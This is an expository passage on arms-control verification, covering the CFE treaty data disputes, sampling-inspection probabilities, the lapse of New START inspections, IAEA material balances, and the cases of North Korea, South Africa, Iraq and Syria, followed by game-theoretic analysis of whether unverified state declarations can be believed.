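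The other part of the dispute was about definitions. The Soviet army had reassigned three motor rifle divisions to the naval infantry and had given more equipment to a new coastal defence force. Soviet diplomats argued that the treaty did not limit this equipment because it did not cover navies. The Soviet Union also left out armoured vehicles that guarded nuclear missile bases. Even after it corrected its data in February 1991, it still left out almost 5,500 items that everyone agreed were west of the Urals. More inspectors would not have helped, since both sides knew how many items there were and where.

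The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet reading. The Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, refused to change anything, and the American negotiator, James Woolsey, told him the United States would accept his position "over my dead body!" Bush held the treaty back from the Senate. In March 1991 Baker told the new Soviet foreign minister that, of the 22 countries that had signed, only the Soviet Union had changed the rules.

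The dispute ended on 14 June 1991, when the Soviet Union made a legally binding promise and the other states accepted it. *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) gives the figures for the first three rows of the table. A separate political pledge covered the equipment in the last row.

| Equipment | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery | What the Soviet Union promised |
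|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | To keep no more than this, and to cut an equal number from other forces |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | The same |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | To keep no more than this, without counting it towards the ceilings |
| East of the Urals | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7,000 | To destroy or convert at least this many by the end of 1995 |

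The navy kept its tanks, and the army paid for them with others. Some of the payment was cheap. To offset 753 armoured vehicles, the Soviet Union only had to take the seats out of one side of as many troop carriers and weld in ammunition racks, which turned them into a type that the treaty did not limit. (Half of the 933 tanks had to go within the treaty zone. When American lawyers pointed out that this made 466 and a half, the Soviet side agreed to round up.)

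Neither government gave up its interpretation of the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* explains that the drafters chose a new phrase for the disputed weapons so that nobody had to admit the treaty limited them. But the Soviet Union accepted that, from then on, land-based equipment of the listed types would count whichever service owned it, unless the texts made a specific exception. Future reassignments to another service would therefore not remove equipment from the count, which probably mattered more to the West than the 933 tanks.

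The pledge on equipment east of the Urals was weaker because inspectors had no right to check it. The Soviet Union promised "sufficient visible evidence", meaning that it would leave the wreckage where satellites could see it. Russia inherited the pledge and fell behind. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, a Russian general said six weeks before the deadline that his country could not afford to finish, and that rain and neglect had ruined the equipment anyway. In 1996 the other parties accepted a new deadline of 2000. Russia agreed to display the vehicles with their hatches and engine covers open to the weather, and to let foreign experts examine them at their own expense. Other governments could follow the delay from outside, but they needed people on site to judge whether a rusting tank would still run.

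### What a sample of sites can find

Inspectors could not visit every declared site in Europe within 120 days, so they relied on samples. Suppose a state declares 100 sites, 5 of which are false because they hold more tanks than the list shows. Inspectors pick 10 sites at random. The chance that the first is honest is 95 in 100. If it is, the chance that the second is honest is 94 in 99, and so on down to 86 in 91 for the tenth. Multiplying these ten fractions gives 0.58, so the inspectors have a 58 per cent chance of seeing only honest sites and a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. In general, for N declared sites, F false ones and n inspections, with C(a, b) standing for the number of ways to choose b things from a:

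chance of finding at least one false site = 1 − C(N − F, n) / C(N, n)

The inspectors need 37 visits to reach 90 per cent in this example. The treaty's baseline quota of a fifth, or 20 visits, gives 68 per cent.

| Sites out of order | 10 inspections | 20 inspections | 37 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false site among the 100 | 10% | 20% | 37% |
| 5 false sites | 42% | 68% | 91% |
| 10 false sites | 67% | 90% | 99% |
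| Any number of undeclared sites | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The chance of finding at least one false site depends mainly on the share of sites inspected and the number of false ones, and hardly at all on the length of the list. If 5 of 1,000 sites are false, 200 visits give a 67 per cent chance, almost the same as 20 visits to 100 sites with 5 false ones. Sampling is therefore better at catching large violations than small ones. At the same inspection rate, if each false site can hide 30 extra tanks, a state hiding 30 has an 80 per cent chance of escaping detection during the baseline period, while a state hiding 300 needs ten false sites and has about a 10 per cent chance.

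Repeated inspections also make detection more likely. After the baseline period, the conventional forces treaty allowed visits to 10 per cent of declared sites in each of the next three years. If the same 5 sites out of 100 stayed false and inspectors drew a fresh random sample each time, their chance of finding at least one over the whole period would rise to 94 per cent. A cheating state could reduce this risk by moving tanks from one false site to another, but the move itself might be detected.

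All these figures assume that a visit to a false site always exposes it. In practice, hosts disputed how much of a site inspectors could see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue* describes a 1993 inspection in which Ukrainian escorts kept an American team away from three of the four battalions at a brigade's base. The team could only record an "ambiguity" in its report and leave the matter to governments. If inspectors recognise a false site only half the time, the probability of finding one in 10 visits in the original example falls from 42 per cent to 23 per cent.

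Inspectors can also do better than chance because they choose where to go. If satellite photographs show fresh tracks or new sheds at twenty of the hundred sites, ten visits there are probably worth more than ten random ones. But states have to fix the quota beforehand, and more visits have drawbacks. Strait and Sicherman, in *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation* (catalogued in 2008), analysed how to set the quota while the treaty was still under negotiation. They listed what governments had to decide first: how likely they wanted to be to catch a violation, how much risk of a false accusation they would accept, how large a violation had to be to matter militarily, and how far they would rely on allies' inspections. Governments cannot calculate the answers to these questions, and one that fears invasion will answer them differently from one that mainly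 wants its own bases left alone.

The United States carried out 44 of the 45 baseline inspections it was entitled to, while Eastern states carried out about two thirds of the 34 they were entitled to at American sites. One Bulgarian inspector called inspections "merely a formality" now that governments had signed the treaty. That was a reasonable view given the politics of 1992, but an inspection quota deters a state from cheating only if other states might use it.

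The last row of the table shows the important weakness, which is that no number of visits to declared depots will find the tanks at Norland's unlisted eleventh depot. Challenge inspections were the remedy, but inspectors needed a lead to use them well. If Norland covers 130,000 square kilometres, it contains 2,000 areas of the maximum size allowed for a challenge, so one chosen at random has a 1 in 2,000 chance of including the depot. A photograph, a defector or an intercepted message can point inspectors to the right area. Inspectors looking for undeclared nuclear and chemical programmes also depend on such leads. Serial numbers help if the hidden tanks turn up at a declared site for repair or training. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Baseline Inspection Operations*, 43 of the 44 American baseline inspections were at declared sites and one, in Belarus, was a challenge.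 American inspectors therefore gathered much more evidence about whether the lists were correct than about whether they were complete.

### The end of the US–Russian exchanges

Almost none of these inspection systems still operate. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019. Russia suspended the conventional forces treaty in 2007 and withdrew from it in 2023, and nearly all the other parties then suspended it too. The remaining treaty, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

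Under New START, as with the Soviet naval tanks, the United States and Russia could agree that the hardware existed and still disagree about the total. The United States had converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52 bombers so that, in its view, they were outside the limits. According to *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the state outlet Sputnik, Russia called their exclusion illegitimate and put the total American excess at 101.

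Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). On 28 February 2023 Russia formally suspended its part in the data exchanges and inspections, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports. It also stopped sending notifications and missile test data. The United States then took reciprocal countermeasures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Both governments said they were still keeping to the treaty's limits. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, judged that the treaty had been reduced to good-faith commitments.

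The loss of inspectors affected the warhead limit most. Satellite images can still show silos, submarines and bombers, but not how many warheads each missile carries. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites expert estimates that each country has about 1,700 deployed warheads, more than the treaty allowed. These estimates do not establish a breach, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. President Trump claimed that New START was being "grossly violated". Inspections could have tested a claim that Russia had too many warheads on its missiles, but by then there had been none for nearly six years.

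New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump did not take up the offer. A promise to keep the limits would not by itself have brought back the lists and visits. On 6 February, the Kremlin announced that both countries saw a need for talks soon. Asked about a report of an informal six-month extension, its spokesman said an informal extension was hard to imagine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington had declined to hold a dialogue under current conditions.

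In November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, and the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) mentions no renewed exchange of data. If the three governments negotiate limits, they can start from old lists of the American and Russian arsenals. China does not publish the size of its arsenal, which outsiders estimate at more than 600 warheads. Like the Warsaw Pact's negotiators in Vienna, China's would have to decide whether to declare a number and what evidence to offer for it.

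## Whether a declaration is complete

Inspectors can weigh the plutonium that a country declares, but they would have to search the whole country to show that it has no more. Checking the items in a declaration cannot reveal undeclared plutonium, unlisted tank depots or off-budget spending.

Nuclear material is easier to trace than money in one respect. To make plutonium, a government has to irradiate uranium in a reactor, dissolve the fuel and store the waste, and each step leaves physical traces and usually paperwork. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can use this evidence to work out what material the country should have and compare that with its declaration.

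### The material balance

The IAEA's basic tool is the material balance. Inspectors take a plant's opening stock, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what is left at the end:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose Norland runs a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in fuel, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 270 kg, so 30 kg are unaccounted for. The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity". According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, this is roughly the amount at which one can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. The unaccounted-for plutonium could be enough for nearly four bombs.

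It could also be measurement error, because all four figures are measurements. If their combined uncertainty is 1 per cent of the year's throughput, it comes to 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity. The 1 per cent is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because Nuclear Engineering International puts the uncertainty of laboratory analysis at 0.1 to 1 per cent, and a plant also has to measure volumes and estimate how much material is stuck in its pipes.

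If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, then with nothing missing the result will fall within 80 kg of zero in about two years out of three. To limit false alarms to one in twenty years, inspectors must wait until at least 132 kg are unaccounted for before raising the alarm. If Norland steals 8 kg, the chance of an alarm is about 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if it steals nothing. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the theft has to reach about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Even with an uncertainty of 0.1 per cent, the theft would have to reach 26 kg.

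Closing the books every month helps inspectors detect a sudden theft. At 667 kg a month, the same 1 per cent error is only 6.7 kg, and inspectors could reliably catch the loss of 22 kg in one month. But Norland could take two thirds of a kilogram each month and have its 8 kg by December. If a scale reads slightly wrong all year, the monthly errors add up instead of cancelling out. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras to check that plutonium leaves the plant only by the declared routes.

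Specialists disagree about how much this weakness matters. The advisers who proposed the IAEA's detection thresholds in 1977 called them provisional guidelines, not requirements, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The researcher Miller argued that they should count as a test of whether safeguards work, partly because the system's credibility depends on it. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* returns to his argument fifteen years later and notes that the thresholds had not changed. I think Miller was right about large plants, because an inspector who can't detect a loss of 8 kg shouldn't report that none occurred, even if the threshold is only a guideline.

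A material balance also covers only the declared plants. If Norland has a secret reactor, inspectors have no records from it to check.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea gave the IAEA its first inventory on 4 May 1992. It declared about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for even a crude bomb, according to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994). North Korean officials said technicians had separated it from a few damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in the spring of 1990. In the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the inspectors' task is to "verify the correctness" of the inventory and to "assess its completeness", and the weaker verb is appropriate for completeness.

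Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where the technicians had handled the purified plutonium, and sent the swipes to laboratories in Europe and the United States. Plutonium contains several isotopes, which are forms of the element with different atomic weights. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, so what the laboratory finds has built up since then. After t years:

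americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5 per cent one year after plutonium is separated, 10 per cent after two years and 16 per cent after three. The single campaign that North Korea declared for 1990 should therefore have left residues of one age. Analyses of the residues instead pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

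Another test led to the same conclusion. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in it, so the plutonium and the waste from the same rods should have had the same share. The shares differed, which implied that North Korea had processed other rods too. North Korea replied that the waste had mixed with older waste from a 1975 experiment, and that the IAEA had misjudged how evenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove box measurements.

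So the declaration was wrong, but nobody could say by how much, because the age of a residue does not depend on the size of the batch it came from. A glove box that held 50 grams of plutonium in 1989 would give the same ratio as one that held 5 kg. The inspectors' results were consistent with the extra plutonium coming either from a small research reactor, in which case it amounted to a few tens of grams at most, or from the larger reactor at Yongbyon, in which case it could have been several kilograms.

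The waste might have settled the matter, because reprocessing more fuel leaves more waste. American satellite photographs showed two places near the plant that looked like hidden waste stores. One was a two-storey building whose lower floor had been hidden by banked-up earth. Trenches that could have held pipes had once connected it to the plant. Inspectors visited the building in September 1992, before seeing the photographs, and noticed only one storey.

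That May, the foreign minister, Kim Yong Nam, had promised that the IAEA "will be able to see anything it likes" (Los Angeles Times, 1992). When the IAEA asked to go below the floor and take samples, North Korea refused, calling both places military sites and objecting that the agency was using another country's intelligence. In February 1993 the IAEA's board demanded access. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had accepted inspections. On 1 April the board found North Korea in non-compliance and declared that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons.

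North Korea then destroyed much of the remaining evidence. It maintained that nearly all the fuel in the Yongbyon reactor had been there since 1986, which would have left little to reprocess. Inspectors could have tested this by measuring a few hundred rods from known positions in the core. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor quickly without letting them choose rods to measure. Once the rods were in a storage pond, nobody could tell where in the core each had been.

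Albright estimated that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kg of plutonium, but warned that such estimates could be too high because no analyst wanted to be caught guessing too low. *The North Korean Plutonium Stock, Mid-2005* later put the reasonable maximum at about 10 kg. North Korea might have had enough plutonium for one or perhaps two bombs, or not enough for any.

### South Africa's uranium

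South Africa declared its nuclear material in October 1991, including a large stock of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to check whether the inventory was complete. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the inspectors got into every place they asked to see. Their best evidence was the operators' old records, many of which went back to the mid-1970s, although the safeguards agreement required operators to keep records for only five years.

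An enrichment plant separates uranium into a product rich in uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, and a depleted remainder. The amount of uranium-235 going in must equal the amount coming out. When the team calculated this balance for South Africa's two enrichment plants, the amounts did not match at either one. The operators had measured the valuable product carefully but had no formal programme for measuring the depleted uranium, because they thought it was worth little. The team therefore looked for other evidence of how much the older plant, which had made the weapon-grade uranium, could have produced. It compared production with records of operating equipment and electricity use since 1980, because a plant that had secretly run for longer should have used more power. The records agreed with one another and with the declaration.

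In September 1992 the inspection team reported that it had found "no evidence" that South Africa's inventory was incomplete. Six months later, the country's president announced that it had once built six nuclear weapons and made the uranium core of a seventh. In 1992 the inspectors had also visited the air force range in the Kalahari desert where engineers had dug two shafts for nuclear tests. They described a corrugated metal building with a concrete floor, took samples and found no evidence of testing. There had been no test, but their report did not mention the shafts.

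The 1992 finding still held after the announcement because the inventory had to list nuclear material, not its history. South Africa had melted down the weapons' uranium and returned it to civilian hands by 6 September 1991, ten days before its agreement with the IAEA took effect. Kelley, who worked on the case as the IAEA's weapons engineer, points out in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that South Africa had no duty to explain where the uranium came from or what it had been for. Its declaration could therefore be complete under the rules without mentioning the six atomic bombs it had built.

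After the announcement, the team went through many thousands of operating records. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that the team substantially reduced the discrepancy at the older plant and found it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have produced what South Africa declared and no more. Neither report gives the size of the remaining discrepancy. The team had not yet resolved the balance at the newer plant, which made uranium for power stations.

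There was less evidence about the weapons themselves. South Africa had finished destroying its weapons documents the day before the announcement. Inspectors matched identification numbers on surviving parts with the builders' logbooks, but they found no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments. South Africa also refused to discuss its foreign suppliers. Kelley judges that its statements about the weapons were true "as far as could be determined". The IAEA formally concluded only in 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. By then it had lost its own files on the daily work of the inspections; some were found in 2008, but someone shredded them.

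I think the finding is strong for the enriched uranium and weaker for everything else. It depended on the government being willing to open its archives and on the operators happening to have kept them. A government could have forged the records, but it would have had to make fifteen years of plant logs and transfers consistent with one another, with about ten years of electricity figures, and with the measured uranium.

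### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq had also promised to declare all its nuclear material, but broke that promise on a large scale. A fertiliser plant at Al Qaim turned out to be a major producer of refined uranium ore. According to Kelley, the United States knew this when it bombed the plant in January 1991, but the IAEA did not. Under routine safeguards, inspectors had had no reason to go there.

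After Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to visit any site and question anyone. The IAEA searched for nuclear weapons, and a new body, the UN Special Commission, searched for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Iraq obstructed both, and for four years it denied ever having an offensive biological programme. The commission's best argument against this denial was a kind of material balance. Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria, and its hospitals could have used only a small fraction. In July 1995, Iraq admitted producing biological agents. It admitted putting them into bombs and missile warheads only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August.

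By then, the weapons were mostly gone. In 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed much of what it had failed to declare, with no inspectors present and few usable records. It had lied about having the weapons, and when it later denied having them, it could not prove they were gone. This had serious consequences for Iraq, and Kelley advises against destroying evidence in future cases before inspectors have analysed it.

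In 2003 Iraq cooperated extensively with the nuclear inspectors, hoping to avoid another invasion. According to Kelley, the inspectors thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. Afterwards, their own search team, the Iraq Survey Group, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme.

A fruitless search should make anyone less suspicious, but how much less depends on how likely hidden weapons seemed beforehand. If p is that first estimate and d is the chance that inspectors would find weapons that exist, the chance that there are weapons after they find none is:

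p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of finding weapons if they exist, and they find none. A government that began with a 30 per cent suspicion should reduce it to 8 per cent, and one that began at 90 per cent should reduce it to 64 per cent. Iraq's earlier lies gave other states good reason to start with a high suspicion, but not to treat each empty site as further proof of concealment, since by this calculation finding nothing can only lower the suspicion. In the nuclear case, inspectors had spent years in the country and knew the old programme well, so their chance of detection was probably high enough to have brought even a firm suspicion close to zero.

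### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) soon found gaps in the declaration, and Bashar al-Assad's government amended it repeatedly. The amendments could not by themselves show whether the government was correcting honest mistakes or conceding only what inspectors had already found. The United Nations' *Letter dated 26 December 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025) enclosed the OPCW's 147th monthly report on Syria's chemical weapons programme.

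After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, Syria's new government had no reason to defend his chemical weapons declaration and invited inspectors to check it. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Assad had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW has reason to believe there are about 100 more.

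According to the news site Arab 48, Syria's delegation to the OPCW said searchers had found 54 bombs like those that Assad's forces dropped on Ltamenah in 2017, 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those they fired at Eastern Ghouta in 2013, ingredients for sarin, and equipment for mixing it. The resemblance does not show when the weapons were made. If Assad's engineers built some of the bombs after 2013, his original list may have been correct without them, but he would have broken the ban by making them and again by not declaring them.

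In August the inspectors confirmed that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The search is continuing, and in November the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, announced that a team had identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

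The documents may be more useful than the bombs for checking whether the declaration is complete. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria* describes one delivery, and by November Syria said it had handed over more than 100,000 pages. It had also let inspectors interview witnesses. If the papers record how much sarin Assad's chemists made and how many shells they filled, inspectors can subtract what Syria used and destroyed to work out how much is still missing. Until they can do that, each new find confirms that the old declaration was incomplete but doesn't show whether the current one is complete.

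### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are the hardest case because the agents can be regrown, so a material balance is of little use. A laboratory can destroy its stock of anthrax, keep one vial and grow as much again within weeks. The same fermenters also make vaccines and animal feed. Inspectors were able to expose Iraq's programme through missing growth medium only because Iraq had imported so much of it.

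Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. Many governments have not filed the reports regularly, and no inspectorate checks those that are filed. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have allowed visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

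*Lessons Learned Dismantlement South Africa's Biological, Chemical and Nuclear Weapons* notes that South Africa ended all three weapons programmes, but only the nuclear dismantlement was verified internationally. The IAEA checked the country's uranium, and nobody has checked its biological programme in the same way.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that held its official texts. It then expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that openly made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. When yearly reports under the convention began in 1987, the Soviet Union submitted them but did not mention the weapons work.

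Other governments learned of the programme's scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 Russia acknowledged in its own return that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. It agreed that year to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, and British and American experts saw several civilian institutes. The three governments never agreed on terms for visiting the main military laboratories, so the experts did not see the sites where they most needed to check whether the work had stopped.

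## What an unverified statement is worth

The Soviet Union's yearly returns under the Biological Weapons Convention looked much as they would have looked if it had had no weapons programme. A sceptic can build a general case against unverified declarations from examples like this, using four premises:

1. The declaring government knows the truth and its readers do not.
2. It wants readers to believe the same thing whatever the truth is, for example that it has no more than 500 tanks.
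3. Writing a false figure costs it no more than writing a true one.
4. Nobody can check the figure, now or later.

If all four conditions hold, a government with hidden tanks will make the same statement as a government without any, and readers learn nothing from it. Suppose Estria thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Norland is hiding tanks, and Norland then declares 500. Norland would have declared 500 in either case, so Estria's estimate should stay at 30 per cent. Estria can learn something from the declaration only if some governments with hidden tanks would not make it. If one in five of them would confess or stay silent, its estimate should fall to 0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7), or about 26 per cent.

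The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is over how often all four are true.

### Costless messages and provable ones

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it does not in itself make the sender better or worse off and nobody can verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. They found that the sender in effect reports only which of several bands the truth lies in, and that the message is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

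Suppose Norland could have any number of tanks up to 1,000, all equally likely. Estria wants to prepare for the true number, and Norland wants it to prepare for 100 fewer. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the number Estria prepares for and the number that side wants. Estria could not believe an exact figure, because Norland would subtract 100. But Norland could say "few" if it had under 700 tanks and "many" if it had more, and Estria would then prepare for 350 or 850, the middle of each band. With exactly 700 tanks, Norland wants Estria to prepare for 600, which is 250 away from both, so either word serves it equally well. With fewer tanks it does better by saying "few", and with more by saying "many", so it has no reason to lie. If Norland wanted Estria to prepare for only 20 fewer, five bands would work. If it wanted 250 fewer, Estria would learn nothing from the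 statement.

Premise 2 is therefore too strong for states whose interests partly overlap, such as allies planning a common defence. It is closer to the truth under a ceiling. Other states most need to rely on Norland's unverified statement then, but it is least useful to them because Norland wants everyone to believe that it has no more than 500 tanks, however many it has.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed the opposite situation, in which the informed side can prove what it says and may withhold information but cannot lie. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable. For example, suppose four states have 400, 450, 500 and 550 tanks, but outsiders do not know which state has which number. Each state wants to look weak and can prove its number by opening its depots. If all four refused,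 outsiders would estimate that each had 475 tanks, the average. The state with 400 therefore does better by opening its depots. The average for the rest is then 500, so the state with 450 opens its depots too, followed by the state with 500. Outsiders then know that the last state has 550 tanks, even if it keeps its depots shut.

Outsiders can learn this much from a state's silence only if they know that the state has the information, that it could prove it without giving anything up, and whether it would like them to guess too high or too low. The US Defense Department cannot prove what its stores are worth, so the gaps in its accounts are not an admission that it has something to hide. A government that doesn't report its military spending to the United Nations isn't withholding proof either, because the report would not have proved anything.

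Most declarations fall between these two extremes. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) models a sender who wants to look better than he is and faces a penalty that grows with the size of his lie, perhaps because an auditor may catch him or because falsifying records takes work. He almost always exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts his claim, so she is not systematically deceived, but she would underrate a sender who told the truth. Claims come close to the truth when the penalty is very large, but many different senders make the same extreme claim when it is small.

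Governments that want to look weakly armed would understate their figures and cluster at the lowest one available. A declaration of zero would then be the least informative. Zero is also the only number of weapons that a party to the Biological Weapons Convention can declare without admitting a breach.

### How false statements come apart

Premise 4 rules out later evidence, but a government can seldom do so. North Korea declared only one plutonium campaign, in 1990. Inspectors with access to its glove boxes could show that this was wrong, because they found residues from 1989 and 1991. Those residues would have contradicted nothing if North Korea had not made the declaration. When inspectors lack such access, exposure can depend on luck. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the discovery of Iraq's concealed programmes to a defection that followed a family dispute.

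A false figure also has to agree with other figures for years, which makes premise 3 doubtful. A forger of South Africa's uranium inventory, for example, would have had to falsify years of plant and electricity records to match. This is much easier when a government declares only a total. The Soviet Union kept up its single-line defence budget for decades, with no other published line to contradict it.

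A declared budget that is too low every year, as China's official budget seems to be, can still show the trend in spending if the hidden share stays about the same. But readers cannot tell from the declared figures alone whether that share has changed. If Norland's true spending rises by half, from 10 to 15 billion crowns, while the share it declares falls from 80 to 60 per cent, its declared spending rises by only an eighth, from 8 to 9 billion.

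A government that stops reporting may attract attention. Germany's blank columns in the League's Year-Book after 1935 stood out because Germany had published figures before and its neighbours still did. But most UN members file no spending return, so one more missing return is hardly noticeable.

### When lying pays

How far these risks deter a government depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Let p be the chance that others detect a lie, G the gain from an undetected lie, and L the loss if caught. Lying pays when:

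(1 − p)G > pL

To deter a lie, the loss must therefore be at least (1 − p) ÷ p times the gain.

| Chance of detection | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 0% | No loss is large enough |
| 1% | 99 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 42% | 1.4 |
| 91% | 0.1 |

If five of a hundred depots have been falsely declared, visiting ten at random has a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. If the chance of detection were zero, the severity of the penalty would not matter because nobody would ever incur it.

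Even without verification, most false statements have some chance of being exposed. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a defector or a photograph will expose a lie, the chance over twenty years is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. But the condition for deterrence assumes that a government loses its gain when caught, and over twenty years the government may already have used that gain. Germany, for example, had its weapons before the Mefo bills fell due. If the government keeps the gain even when caught, the loss must be 1 ÷ p times the gain to deter lying. At a 42 per cent chance of detection, that is 2.4 times the gain instead of 1.4.

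False alarms weaken deterrence further, because an honest government may be punished too. A government gains by lying when (1 − p)G > (p − f)L, where p is the chance that a lie raises an alarm, f is the chance of a false alarm, G is the gain from an undetected lie and L is the loss from punishment. At Norland's reprocessing plant, stealing 8 kg of plutonium raised the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to only about 6. To deter the theft, the loss would have to be more than eighty times the gain.

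Other governments must also be willing to impose the loss. When Russia missed its deadline for scrapping Soviet equipment east of the Urals, they gave it another five years.

### Why states refuse checks that would help them

An honest government ought to welcome a high chance of detection, because it makes its statements believable. Coe and Vaynman explain why many refuse inspections all the same. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret, and the other may respond by attacking or by arming too. Both would save money if the first state agreed not to arm and the second rewarded it for keeping its word. If Norland is the state that might arm, it will keep the deal only if the following holds (leaving out a small discount for the future):

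(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λW − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that Estria detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward that Estria can offer and then withdraw, W is what Norland gains by becoming armed instead of being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the effort. If λ is 10 per cent, S is 10, W is 60 and k is 1, then τ must be at least 44 per cent. If Norland could arm faster, raising λ to 15 per cent, τ would have to be at least 76 per cent.

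Norland could always provide that much transparency by letting in enough inspectors. If inspections revealed only whether Norland was arming, some deal would be possible however great its temptation to cheat. But inspectors who look for forbidden weapons also see where the permitted ones are and how well they work. Beyond a certain level of access, Estria would gain more by using this knowledge against Norland than by keeping the deal. If that level is below the 44 per cent needed for transparency, no level of access satisfies both sides.

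In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had become dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called the shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France under the Locarno treaty, and inspections would have shown the French how little that promise was worth. But France would not accept limits on land and air forces without inspections, because it could not otherwise be sure about Germany. The powers did limit large warships, which took years to build in the open and which spies and newspapers could count.

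The British case also shows why a refusal is hard to interpret. In Milgrom's model, buyers know that a salesman who stays silent is hiding a fault, but a government that keeps inspectors out may be hiding that it has too many weapons or that it has too few.

American officials misread Iraq's refusals in this way. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. According to Coe and Vaynman, almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such places. The office also protected Saddam personally, at a time when the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him and the CIA was reportedly using inspection visits to contact plotters. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence that it still had weapons to hide.

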